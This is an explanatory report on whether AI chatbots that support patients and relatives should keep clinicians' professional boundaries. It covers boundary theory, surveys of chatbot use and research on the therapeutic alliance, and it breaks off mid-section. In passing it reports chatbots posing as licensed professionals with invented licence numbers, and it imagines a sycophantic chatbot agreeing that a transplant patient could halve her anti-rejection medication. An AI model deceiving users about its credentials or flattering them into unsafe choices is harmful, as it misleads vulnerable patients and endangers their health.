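# Professional Boundaries for AI Systems That Care for Patients and Families

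## What are professional boundaries, and which AI systems raise the question?

Professional boundaries are the limits that doctors, nurses, therapists and other clinicians keep in their relationships with patients. They cover how long a session lasts, what a clinician may accept from a patient, how much clinicians say about their private lives, and whether the two may also be friends, business partners or lovers. Clinicians developed these limits for human beings meeting in consulting rooms, but since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many patients and relatives have begun confiding in computer programs, which answer fluently at any hour and are often free. The companies and hospitals that run these programs now face the practical question of whether the programs should keep boundaries too, and which ones.

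A 57-year-old woman with a transplanted kidney lives in a small city in eastern China. Every few months she makes a two-day trip to Hangzhou to see her nephrologist, who gives her five minutes at best. One winter she began asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about her symptoms. She can question it for as long as she likes, and it replies with bullet points, flow charts and emojis. *My mom and Dr. DeepSeek*, from the Online Journalism Awards, summarizes reporting on the case by her daughter, Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World.

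Suppose she opens the app every night, and it stores what she wrote last week, returns to it later, and soothes her when she fears losing the kidney. Suppose also that the company behind it benefits more the longer she types. Products with each of these features are already on the market. If a nurse called a patient every night and earned more the longer they talked, a supervisor would want to know why, even if the calls were doing the patient a great deal of good.

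### Why clinicians keep boundaries

Professional boundaries are needed more because patients are vulnerable than because clinicians are suspect. A patient is ill or frightened, which makes her easier to hurt and to influence. She knows less medicine than the person treating her, and she tells that person things she may tell nobody else while hearing little in return. She also cannot easily judge her care. She may feel better after a consultation because the treatment was good or only because the company was pleasant, and she may feel worse because she heard something true. Patients therefore find it harder than ordinary customers do to protect themselves by inspecting what they are offered and going elsewhere.

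Law and professional ethics place a duty of loyalty on the stronger party. Lawyers call this duty *fiduciary*, meaning that someone who holds power over another person's interests must use it for that person's benefit. Legal systems differ on how far doctors are fiduciaries in the strict sense, but hardly anyone in the professions disputes that clinicians owe their patients loyalty. Boundaries are one way clinicians meet that duty.

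The fee is a good example. In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), the psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard count money as a boundary because it defines the relationship between therapist and patient: "This is not love, it's work." In their experience as consultants, trouble starts when a therapist stops thinking of therapy as work. A fee also lets the patient see what the therapist gets out of the arrangement, which someone who confides in a free chatbot can't see.

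### Crossings, violations and the bond

Gutheil and Gabbard wrote during a wave of sexual misconduct cases against American therapists, and they objected to lawyers treating every departure from routine as proof of wrongdoing. They defined some terms to allow finer judgments.

A *boundary* is the edge of appropriate conduct in a professional role. One test for finding it is to ask, "Is this what a therapist does?" The question applies to time, money, gifts, self-disclosure, touch and other matters. For example, a therapist keeps a boundary by ending the session on time.

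A *boundary crossing* is a neutral term for a departure from usual professional practice. In one of Gutheil and Gabbard's cases, a therapist sent flowers to the hospital when a patient who had struggled for years with infertility, and had adopted a child, unexpectedly gave birth. They think this crossing was appropriate.

A *boundary violation* is a crossing that harms or exploits the patient, so whether a gift is a violation depends on what it does to the patient. Another therapist held out a tissue in a hand-tooled leather case to a client in tears and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as an unconscious bribe to head off the client's anger.

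So nobody can tell from the act alone whether it is a violation. A patient who suffered serious violations in childhood may be hurt by a gesture that most people would find kind, and a crossing often stops being harmful once the two people can talk about it. (Gutheil and Gabbard depart from their own convention later in the article, when they call a therapist's disclosure of certain private details a violation "in any case".) The definition is harder for software designers to apply. A therapist decides about flowers for one woman, whose history she knows, while a developer who has a chatbot send the first message each morning decides for every user at once, including the fragile ones.

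A *dual relationship*, or multiple relationship, is a second relationship that a professional has with a patient alongside the professional one. Gutheil and Gabbard repeat the case of a patient who fell behind with her bills and, at her therapist's suggestion, cleaned the office once a week in part payment. As both patient and cleaner, she could hardly complain in one role without risking the other.

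*Transference* is a psychoanalytic term for feelings and expectations that a patient carries over from earlier relationships, especially with parents, and directs at the therapist. For example, a man might hear his father's contempt in a therapist's mild question about his job. One need not accept much psychoanalysis to see that a patient's feelings about a carer may have little to do with how the carer behaves.

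The *therapeutic alliance* is agreement between patient and therapist on the goals and tasks of treatment, together with the bond between them. For example, a patient and her therapist may both want her to be able to leave the house again and both think short daily walks are the way to do it, and she may trust the therapist enough to try. Researchers have begun to measure this alliance between people and software. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a six-item questionnaire.

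*Attachment* is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular figure and is distressed by its loss. In a transcript released by JMIR Publications, a user called Sofia pleads with a chatbot that has lost its record of her after an update: "It's me. It's Sofia. You know me." Unlike an alliance, attachment requires no agreement about work to be done, so a patient may be deeply attached to a carer who is not helping her. Reliance on one source of comfort becomes *emotional dependence* when it displaces other support or makes leaving hard, as when a widower stops answering his sister's calls because the chatbot is easier company.

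The last term, *sycophancy*, comes from AI research and means an AI system's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. If the woman with the transplant wrote that her anti-rejection tablets made her feel ill, and the chatbot agreed that she could halve them, its reply would be dangerously sycophantic.

### Which systems count

In this report, an *AI caregiver* is any AI system that has a continuing supportive relationship with a patient or a patient's relative about health, regardless of how its maker marketed it. The *operator* is the company or institution that runs the system and sets its aims.

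The clause about selling is needed because companies can present a product as life advice, coaching or support and so avoid calling it therapy. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of forensic psychiatry, criticizes this practice. A patient can't settle the matter by asking the chatbot, either. The editorial cites investigative reporting in which chatbots on Character.ai and Meta's platforms claimed to be licensed professionals and invented licence numbers.

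A better way to sort the systems is by their purpose, by who supervises them, and by who answers for what they do.

| Kind of AI caregiver | Purpose | Supervision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised therapy chatbot | Easing a mental health problem | Clinicians help to design it and set its crisis procedures | The developer, and any clinician who recommends it |
| Patient-facing clinical agent | A task within a course of care, such as calling patients after discharge | Staff of the hospital, clinic or insurer | The institution, along with its supplier |
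| Companion app | An ongoing emotional relationship with an AI character | Usually no clinician | The company |
| General assistant used for support | Almost any task | Usually no clinician; the company's own safety staff | The company, which does not offer it as health care |
| Social robot | Company, stimulation or reminders, often for older people | Relatives or care-home staff, if anyone | The maker and the care provider, in unclear shares |

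Wysa is a supervised therapy chatbot, as Woebot was before it closed. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped design both, scripts govern much of the dialogue, and the makers label them as an addition to professional care. Newer systems, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, generate their replies freely. Companion apps include Replika, Character.ai and Nomi. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* lists human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory among their common features. People also talk to Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use with people who have dementia, although it cannot converse.

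*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* groups the widely available commercial chatbots as "social chatbots" because no licensed professional oversees them and their makers gain from keeping users engaged. That grouping is sensible for questions of safety, but it hides a difference that matters for boundaries. The maker of a companion app sells the user's bond with the chatbot, whereas with a general assistant that bond is mostly a by-product.

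In practice, one system can fit several rows of the table. Kristin Neva, whose husband has the degenerative nerve disease ALS, describes in *Finding comfort in AI* how members of an online group for caregivers turned to ChatGPT for support. One of them advised telling it to "respond like a counselor" or "respond like a friend". A human professional would need years of training to be a counselor and would have to think hard before also becoming a client's friend, but a ChatGPT user can switch between the two roles with a short instruction. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) notes that technology companies have also launched dedicated health products that users can connect to their medical records. These products have the purpose of a clinical agent but, like consumer apps, belong to technology companies.

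General assistants probably account for most use of chatbots for mental health support. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots for this purpose, and found that 87% used ChatGPT and fewer than 3% used Replika. The researchers recruited through open calls, so the exact shares are unreliable, but recruitment alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other provider.

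### How many people use them

Surveys from 2026 give different totals, largely because pollsters ask about different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows 20% using them for medical advice and 4% for companionship. The day after that survey closed, KFF began asking 1,343 US adults a broader question, whether they had sought information or advice from AI about their mental health in the past year. Sixteen percent said they had, including 28% of adults under 30 and 30% of the uninsured. The total was 32% when physical health was included. In June, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why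 Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and that 18% of adults used them to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

Some of the larger headline figures count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Since half of US adults use chatbots, that share comes to about one adult in six, which is what KFF found. In the same study, the share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) found a similar share in Britain, where 31% of regular users turned to these systems for personal and emotional support.

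Almost all of these figures count any use, however slight, but an AI system counts as a caregiver only if it has a continuing relationship with the person. The woman who writes every night is in a minority. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, but only 4% did so daily. In Bernaerts and colleagues' other sample, of 73 Belgian students, none talked to a chatbot about mental health daily and two-thirds did so rarely.

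ChatGPT is not marketed or regulated as health care, but OpenAI has said that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users.

Relatives use these systems too, though the evidence is thinner. Caregiver Action Network's *Caregiver Tech Insights Survey* (2026) found that 59% of 272 family caregivers had tried AI tools for caregiving or used them regularly. The charity polled its own email list, which probably inflates the figure. The most common use was to understand a diagnosis. Caregivers may find comfort in the tools later or incidentally, as happened in Neva's group.

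Many people do not tell their therapist, or anyone else, about this use. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of those users had told no one. In the Belgian survey, 35 of the 42 students who were or had been in treatment had not told their therapist. Some patients do tell their clinicians. In an American Psychological Association survey cited in Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026), 77% of psychologists had spoken with patients who used AI for added support. But a psychologist sees many patients and would count toward that 77% even if only one of them mentioned it.

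In the KFF poll, 85% of those who had consulted AI about their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers. That deserves some weight, but the argument for boundaries starts from the fact that patients have difficulty judging their own care, and growing fond of the caregiver does not make that easier. Only 42% of the same group went on to see a mental health professional, who might have judged the AI's care for them. We therefore need to find out which limits an AI caregiver should keep, and how a patient's attachment to it can hide or help cause harmful conduct.

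## How do clinicians judge whether crossing a boundary is safe?

Therapists usually have to decide about a boundary within seconds, such as when a patient offers a gift or asks about the therapist's holiday plans. Clinicians therefore try to learn beforehand where trouble tends to start, and they review what they did afterwards.

### Nine places where trouble starts

Gutheil and Gabbard sort boundary problems into nine domains: role; time; place and space; money; gifts and services; clothing; language; self-disclosure; and physical contact.

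Role comes first because the other limits mostly follow from it. One patient, trying to convey how bad things had been, leapt from her chair, knelt at her therapist's feet and clasped his hand. He gently told her that this was interesting but wasn't therapy, and asked her to sit down again. They then talked about it, which allowed her to put into words what she had been acting out. A therapist can also make the mistake of accepting the role that a patient offers. In Gutheil and Gabbard's psychoanalytic view, almost every patient half wishes for a therapist who will be the ideal parent, and a therapist who tries to be one is promising something nobody can provide.

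The fixed length of a session reassures many patients, who know that the painful remembering will stop at a set time. One psychiatrist visited a woman on his ward from two until six in the morning, blaming his schedule, and the relationship became sexual. Telephone calls between sessions are harder to judge. Some patients with borderline personality disorder, which often involves a terror of abandonment, panic between appointments because they feel that the therapist has ceased to exist, so some therapists take their calls. Others agree with patients at the outset that only an emergency justifies a call, because they think the calls set the treatment back.

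Affairs between therapists and patients often pass through a stage of sessions over lunch, and a conversation in a parked car will not look like therapy to a jury. Yet a behavior therapist may properly ride in a car, a lift or an aeroplane with a patient who is afraid of them. One analyst agreed to attend a patient's wedding, then changed his mind and did not go. When the patient's first child died, the analyst went to the funeral. The patient found both decisions helpful.

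Money causes trouble mostly when therapists avoid discussing it. A therapist who is too shy to mention an unpaid bill lets it grow, and is soon too angry to raise it calmly. Gutheil and Gabbard don't object to free treatment, provided the therapist deliberately chooses it and tells the patient. They are wary of gifts, even generous ones. When Freud heard that a patient meant to buy his collected works, he gave him the set, and the patient immediately found that he could no longer use his dreams in the analysis. But when a doctor gives a patient a layman's book about bipolar disorder, the gift helps the patient manage the illness.

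A therapist's clothing can raise boundary concerns. One patient who accused her therapist of sexual misconduct complained that he left his top two shirt buttons undone, though a jury rejected the accusation. Language is subtler, since using a patient's first name may convey warmth or false friendship. A middle-aged woman asked her therapist for more than a year to call her by her first name. The therapist declined, and they explored the request instead. She later said the formality had helped her trust the therapist, because boundaries in her family had been badly blurred, to the point of sexual abuse.

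Therapists can harmlessly use examples from their own lives to illustrate a point, but hearing about their finances, fantasies or family troubles usually burdens the patient. Even a remark about other patients can intrude. When one woman dreamed of Nazis, her therapist suggested that the dream was about him and told her that other patients had had similar dreams in response to his German surname. She felt that he had let those other people into her session.

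Gutheil and Gabbard thought in 1993 that a handshake was about the limit of acceptable touch, though they allowed that doctors might reasonably want to pat the hand of a patient with AIDS who felt like a leper. One therapist hugged a patient at the start and end of every session. When the therapist later ended the treatment, the patient was furious and accused her of sexual misconduct. The claim was probably false, but the insurer settled because it doubted that a jury would believe the hugs happened only at the start and end of sessions. Gutheil and Gabbard also object on clinical grounds that a hug offers the patient some of the parental affection she missed as a child, when therapy is meant to help her mourn it, and leads her to expect that her other wishes will come true as well.

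Some of this advice protects patients, but some of it, such as the handshake rule, mainly protects doctors from legal action. Anyone borrowing the list should distinguish between the two.

### Coffee and doughnuts

In Gutheil and Gabbard's mildest case, a patient walked in while her therapist was pouring coffee. He felt he couldn't politely leave her out, so he offered her some. She brought doughnuts to the next session.

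A therapist offered his patient coffee, and a week later she brought doughnuts. As far as anyone knows, no harm came of it, but the case shows how a boundary can shift when both people are only being polite. Offering coffee briefly made the therapist a host and his patient a guest, and guests like to give something back. Her doughnuts were a larger gesture than his coffee because she had to plan ahead and buy them. They also put him in a more awkward position than he was in the week before. Refusing them would snub her for returning a courtesy he began, but eating one would make refreshments part of the sessions, and a sandwich at noon would then be only a little more. Each step looks small because people compare it with the previous step and not with where they started.

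He can still stop without hurting her. He might thank her and ask what made her think of bringing them. Perhaps she is fond of him, fears she is a burden, or was simply well brought up. Whatever her answer, they can use it in the therapy. If neither of them mentions the doughnuts, she will probably bring more. Therapists have not always worried about this. The English analyst Donald Winnicott's sessions with one patient always ended with coffee and biscuits, a habit Gutheil and Gabbard list among the practices of great analysts that the profession no longer accepts.

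### Rules for deciding

A second relationship is easier to spot than a series of courtesies, and the professions have written rules about it. The American Psychological Association (APA) covers this in standard 3.05 of *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002). The standard applies to a second role with the patient, a relationship with someone close to the patient (which matters when relatives are involved), and a promise to enter into either in future. Psychologists must not enter into a second relationship if they could reasonably expect it to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploiting or harming the patient. A second relationship without these risks is not unethical. "Reasonable" means the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have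 known.

The APA's test depends on what a psychologist could expect, whereas Gutheil and Gabbard define a violation by what the crossing did to the patient. A psychologist can therefore meet the APA's standard and still harm a patient, or breach it without causing harm.

The test is easy to apply at the extremes. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (2003), a review of boundary problems in psychotherapy, opens with a psychiatrist who treated a woman for ten years and during that time sold her two of his boats, which she had not seen. He bought her silver service, appraised at $1,600, for $200, and her father's coin collection for $1,000. She needed the $1,000 to get one of the boats into the water. Within a year the bank had repossessed the boat and she had declared bankruptcy. A psychiatrist who is selling a boat can't be objective about whether his patient should buy it. By contrast, a therapist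 in a small town may find that a patient bags her groceries. This is also a second relationship, but the therapist has little to gain from it and hardly any way to use it to hurt the patient.

Between the extremes clinicians need a procedure. Pope and Keith-Spiegel's *A practical approach to boundaries in psychotherapy* (2008) sets out nine steps for a therapist who is thinking of crossing a boundary:

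1. Imagine the best and worst outcomes of crossing it, and also of not crossing it.
2. Look up what researchers have found about this kind of crossing.
3. Check the ethics codes, professional guidelines and law.
4. Have at least one colleague who can be trusted to give an honest opinion.
5. Take any unease or doubt seriously, and find out where it comes from.
6. Explain to patients at the start how the therapy works, as part of their consent to it.
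7. Refer elsewhere any patient whom you can't treat competently or work with well.
8. Get the patient's informed consent to any crossing you plan.
9. Write down why you expect the crossing to help.

Few of these steps would have helped the man with the carafe, who had no time to look anything up. But therapists take several of them long before a particular question arises, which gives them a basis for deciding quickly. The first step is the least obvious because it requires the therapist to consider the harm of refusing. Pope's *Dual Relationships, Multiple Relationships, & Boundary Decisions* reproduces a similar list by the psychologist Jeffrey Barnett, who adds that a crossing should fit the treatment plan and the patient's diagnosis, history, culture and values.

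Nurses wash and dress people, see them at home and meet their families, so a rule against touch would be useless to them. *A Nurse's Guide to Professional Boundaries*, from the US National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), instead places every relationship between nurse and patient on a continuum. Under-involvement, at one end, includes disinterest, neglect and abandonment. Over-involvement, at the other, includes boundary crossings, violations and sexual misconduct. The therapeutic relationship lies between them, with no definite line separating it from either. A cold nurse therefore also fails her patient, which is easy to overlook because the literature on boundaries grew out of lawsuits over sex.

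After a nurse crosses a boundary, the guide has her and her colleagues establish whether she knew she was crossing it and why she did it. They consider whether the crossing had a therapeutic purpose and was in the patient's best interest, whether it improved the nursing care or detracted from it, and whether she consulted a supervisor or colleague and documented it. NCSBN advises examining a single crossing and avoiding repeated ones. Its warning signs include keeping secrets with a patient, spending more time with one patient than the work requires, speaking badly of colleagues to the family, and believing that nobody else understands or can help the patient. A nurse could show several of these signs while being very kind, and the patient might feel no distress until the harm was done.

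### The slippery slope

Much of the anxiety about small boundary crossings comes from the claim that they can lead to sexual misconduct. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a typical progression in which therapist and patient begin to use first names and talk about personal matters. A pat on the shoulder becomes a hug, sessions move to lunch, sometimes with alcohol, then to dinner, and after films and other outings they have sex. Moving directly from talking to intercourse is rare.

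Licensing boards and juries have been tempted to infer sexual misconduct from lesser boundary crossings. One Massachusetts board held that a doctor's undisputed intimacy with a patient supported the inference that they had sexual relations, but the doctor eventually cleared his name.

The board's reasoning confuses two probabilities. One is the chance that a therapist who has had sex with a patient made small crossings first. The other is the chance that a therapist who makes small crossings will go on to have sex with a patient. The first can be very high while the second is low. Here is an invented population of 1,000 therapists:

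| | Made small crossings | Made none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later had sex with a patient | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Never did | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 offenders, 45 (90%) made small crossings first. But 710 therapists made small crossings, such as hugging a patient or talking about their holidays, and only those 45, about 6%, were offenders. An investigator who interviewed only offenders would see small crossings leading to offences in almost every case, and would wrongly expect the same of the other 94% or so of therapists who made them.

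Crossings are still some evidence of risk. Among the therapists who made none, 5 in 290 offended, or just under 2%, so in this population a therapist who makes crossings is between three and four times as likely to offend as one who makes none. A pattern of crossings is stronger evidence than a single one. If 40 of the offenders went through a series of crossings, each more intimate than the last, and only 40 of the other 950 therapists did, then half of the therapists with such a series would be offenders. A supervisor should therefore worry much more about a relationship that is becoming steadily more intimate than about a single crossing, such as one cup of coffee.

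Figures on how often boundary crossings lead to exploitation are scarce. The psychiatrist Jerome Kroll objected that those who warned of this slippery slope had never supplied the base rate, meaning the number of therapists who routinely make such crossings and exploit nobody. *Boundary Violations* (Kroll, 2001) does cite one useful survey, in which almost 70% of psychologists reported using self-disclosure as a technique at least sometimes. Even on the pessimistic assumption that one psychologist in ten eventually had sex with a patient, and that all of them used self-disclosure, about six in seven of the psychologists who used it would never have had sex with a patient.

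The largest early survey of dual relationships, by Borys and Pope (1989), was sent to 4,800 American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. It covered second professional roles, social and financial dealings with patients, and incidental involvements. About half replied. Most considered such conduct unethical under most conditions, and most said they rarely or never engaged in it. If those answers are accurate, a business deal with a patient is a far stronger warning sign than self-disclosure, because fewer innocent therapists make one. But people may under-report conduct they disapprove of, and those who didn't reply may have had more to hide. Gutheil and Gabbard cite the survey among their evidence that boundary violations often accompany or precede sexual misconduct. A survey taken at one time can show that two kinds of conduct occur together, but not that one leads to the other.

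A reliable figure for the second probability also wouldn't prove that crossings cause misconduct. Some therapists may drift into misconduct as each concession makes the next one easier, and a rule against lunch with patients might stop them. Others may intend from the start to seduce the patient and use lunch as a means, and they would find another way if a rule banned it.

### The case against strictness

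Five years after their first article, the psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard complained in *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998) about how others had interpreted and used it. They describe an internist whose patient sobbed in his office over several deaths in her family. He telephoned her that evening to see if she was all right, and she later reported him to the licensing board for the call. In another example, a case manager, whose job was to give practical help, drove a paranoid young woman to appointments and took the patient's family to the beach with her own. When the case manager became pregnant and had to end the relationship, the patient had her parents bring an ethics complaint. No evidence of harm or exploitation emerged, but the board judged the case manager by the standards of a psychoanalyst.

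Clinicians can judge whether crossing a boundary is safe by looking at the context. Driving a patient home in a blizzard is easier to justify in a prairie town than in a city with a subway, and it matters whether the therapist also offers lifts in fine weather. Clinicians can also consider what boundaries are for, which is to make closeness safe. When a patient can rely on the outward limits, therapist and patient can let the conversation become very intimate. A therapist who is afraid to respond to a woman whose son has just died defeats that purpose, even though the limit is kept.

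Kroll goes further and doubts that many of these limits are boundaries. Schools of therapy once differed on whether to use first names, charge a fee or answer a question about a holiday, and these were treated as choices of technique. In his view, calling such choices boundaries makes one school's preferences look like ethics, and therapists who chose differently must then defend themselves in court. He also describes how keeping a distance can harm patients. One trainee analyst was so strictly neutral that he could not respond when a patient told him her baby was seriously ill. He still did not ask about the baby at the next session, and she told him he was sicker than she was and left. In a study of trauma patients that Kroll cites, therapists who refused requests for self-disclosure or touch without explaining why caused much more distress than those who disclosed a little, agreed to nonsexual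 touch or gave frank reasons for refusing. Kroll concedes that the patients were reporting on their own therapists, so their feelings about them may have affected their answers.

Writing about rural practice, Robert Simon and a colleague warn against barter with a story about an island's only psychiatrist, who is treating a farmer's wife for postpartum depression. When the couple run out of money, the farmer offers to grow melons on the psychiatrist's land and pay from his share of the proceeds. The psychiatrist instead demands 5,000 chicks to start her husband in the poultry business, which until then has been the farmer's alone. Her husband makes a windfall, the farmer's profits suffer, and when the patient relapses a year later, she feels unable to come back. Kroll thinks the story is about greed and that the psychiatrist should have accepted the melon offer. The APA's test supports his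 view, because the melons would have given her little reason to act against her patient, whereas the chicks made her household a competitor of the patient's.

The psychologist Ofer Zur argues in *Do Boundaries In Therapy Protect Or Harm?* (2004) that strict boundaries can help abusers. He says that exploitation thrives in isolation, as in violent families and cults, and that a therapist has more power over a patient who sees him only behind a closed door than over one who also knows something of his character from a shared church or sports league. His point about secrecy is fair, but his evidence is analogy, and a therapist can reduce secrecy by talking to colleagues without also joining a patient's sports league. Zur also misrepresents Gutheil and Gabbard by attributing to them the belief that crossings inevitably lead to violations, which they had expressly denied.

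Neither side has much data. In their pilot study *Clinicians' Perceptions of Boundaries in Brazil and the United States*, Miller, Commons and Gutheil (2006) noted how little empirical research existed on the subject. The critics have nonetheless shown that refusing to cross a boundary can harm a patient and that a list of forbidden acts will prohibit many harmless ones, but not that therapists can safely trust their own judgment about which acts are harmless.

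### Safeguards

Clinicians can check that sense in several ways, first by talking to the patient. *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* describes a therapist whose patient asked, at the end of a frustrating session, where she was going the following week. Without thinking, she told him that she was visiting her mother, who was very ill. He left looking worried. She then realized that she had felt guilty about being distracted and had wanted him to forgive her. When she returned, she told him that she probably shouldn't have burdened him with the news and asked how he had taken it. He said that his mother had always confided her problems in him, and the slip became useful material for his therapy.

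Discussing a boundary crossing with a patient works only if the patient can say what is bothering them. An analyst who had moved from Vienna to the American Midwest helped his women patients off with their coats, as was polite in Vienna. One of them had developed erotic feelings for him that she was too embarrassed to mention, and when he helped her on the first cold day of winter, she felt as if he were undressing her. He asked what was wrong, but she could only mumble that she wasn't used to it. Seeing her discomfort, he stopped helping her with her coat, but it was a long time before they could discuss the reason.

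Therapists who document a boundary crossing have to state their reasons while the event is fresh, and someone else can examine the record later. Reluctance to write the note may be a sign that the crossing was unwise. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Gutheil, quoted in Pope's *Dual Relationships, Multiple Relationships, & Boundary Decisions*, give an example that combines documentation with discussion. A clinician driving home through deep snow sees his last patient of the day struggling along on foot and gives him a lift. He behaves professionally during the ride and leaves clinical matters for the next appointment. Back at the office, he writes down what happened and why. At the next session, he asks the patient how the ride felt and records that discussion too.

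Consultation brings in someone with nothing to gain from the relationship. According to *This Couldn't Happen to Me*, therapists who ask for it often begin by saying that they don't usually do this with their patients, but in this case they have. This is a warning sign, because the belief that one patient is special often comes before longer sessions, unpaid bills and meetings outside the office. The therapists who most need a consultation may avoid it. One senior therapist refused because he knew the consultant would tell him to end the relationship.

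For clinicians working alone, the psychiatrists Richard Epstein and Robert Simon devised the *Exploitation Index* in 1990, a questionnaire about therapists' current behavior with patients. They meant it to help therapists notice a drift while it was still easy to correct. Gutheil and Gabbard thought it useful for some clinicians but cautioned that relationships vary a good deal between therapists and among one therapist's patients. The Index also relies on honest answers from therapists who may be deceiving themselves. Kroll doubts that ignorance is usually the problem. He cites surveys in which better-trained therapists, including those who had been through therapy themselves, had higher rates of sexual offences against patients, and he concludes that most offenders know they are doing wrong. A questionnaire can help therapists who would stop if they noticed what was happening, but a colleague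 or licensing board has to stop those who knowingly carry on.

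## Does a stronger bond improve outcomes, with a human or with an AI?

Many therapists think patients recover partly through the relationship itself. They would say that the trainee analyst who never asked about his patient's sick baby not only lost the patient but also withheld part of the treatment. If they are right, an operator could argue that an AI caregiver should become as close to its users as possible, and that any boundary that reduces the closeness also reduces the benefit. Psychologists have studied this question in human therapy since the late 1970s, but only recently with software.

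### Goals, tasks and bond

Freud complained that even his most brilliant results could suddenly vanish when something disturbed his personal relation with a patient. As Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, later analysts argued about what in that relation helped patients, and in the 1970s the psychologist Edward Bordin gave an answer that therapists of any school could accept. He divided the alliance into goals, tasks and bond, and expected different therapies to need these parts in different proportions. A therapist who asks a man with a fear of dogs to stroke one needs his firm agreement to the task, while an analyst who expects him to talk freely for years may depend more on the bond.

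Liking a therapist and seeing the point of the treatment don't always go together. A patient may be very fond of her therapist but think his breathing exercises are a waste of time, or she may find him rather dull but do the homework every night because she can see the point of it.

Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, which Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989. In the common short form, a patient rates twelve statements from 1 to 5, with four each on the bond, goals and tasks. A typical statement about the bond is "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare", and one about goals is "We agree on what is important for me to work on". The statements about tasks cover whether the patient thinks she and her therapist are tackling the problem in the right way. The inventory measures a modest kind of bond, which includes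 respecting the therapist and feeling appreciated by him but not missing him at weekends.

The inventory is one of many instruments for measuring the alliance. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 in the research they reviewed, and even the best established ones share less than half of their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may be measuring rather different things. The same statement can also change in meaning for one patient over time. A patient can easily agree with "I feel that my therapist appreciates me" in the first week, but her agreement means more after she has told the therapist something shameful.

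### The size of the link

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent studies, published between 1978 and 2017, that covered more than 30,000 patients. In each study, researchers measured the alliance during therapy and the outcome at the end. The average correlation between the two in face-to-face therapy was r = .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299). Only 2% of the studies found that patients with better alliances did worse.

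Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. Here .278² is .077, or about 8%. The other 92% of the variation in patients' outcomes reflects everything else, including how ill they were, what happened to them that year, what the therapist did, and measurement error.

Researchers often convert r into Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual spread of scores around the average. If half the patients had the better alliance and half the worse, then

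d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.556 / 0.961 ≈ 0.58.

Psychologists conventionally call that a medium-sized difference. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 of every 100 patients with a below-average alliance. An advantage of that size would be valuable to a clinic, but nobody could use it to predict how a particular patient will fare.

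The correlation was about the same in every school of therapy, which supports Bordin's claim that the alliance is not specific to any one school. But it was lower for some patients, at .14 among people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems and .15 among people with eating disorders. Alliance scores from the last few sessions correlated with outcome at .30, and scores from the first five sessions at .22. Patients who rate the alliance and their outcome in the same fortnight tend to give matching answers, so the early figure, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes, is the better guide to what an alliance can predict.

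For therapy by internet, e-mail, video or telephone, the correlation was r = .275 across 23 samples with 1,178 patients, almost exactly the figure for therapy in person. The alliance apparently doesn't matter less at a distance, though some researchers had expected it to. The result is encouraging for anyone building software, but most of these patients were taking online courses of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test their anxious or gloomy thoughts and change what they do, and a human therapist was usually involved.

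### Does the alliance cause the improvement?

A correlation of this size could arise even if the alliance did not improve outcomes. A patient who starts sleeping better after the second session has a reason to think well of her therapist, so early improvement may raise the alliance score. People who were only mildly ill, or who get on with everybody, may score well on both alliance and outcome. Randomly assigning some patients to a bad alliance would be a cleaner test, but no ethics committee would allow it, and researchers would not know how to do it properly.

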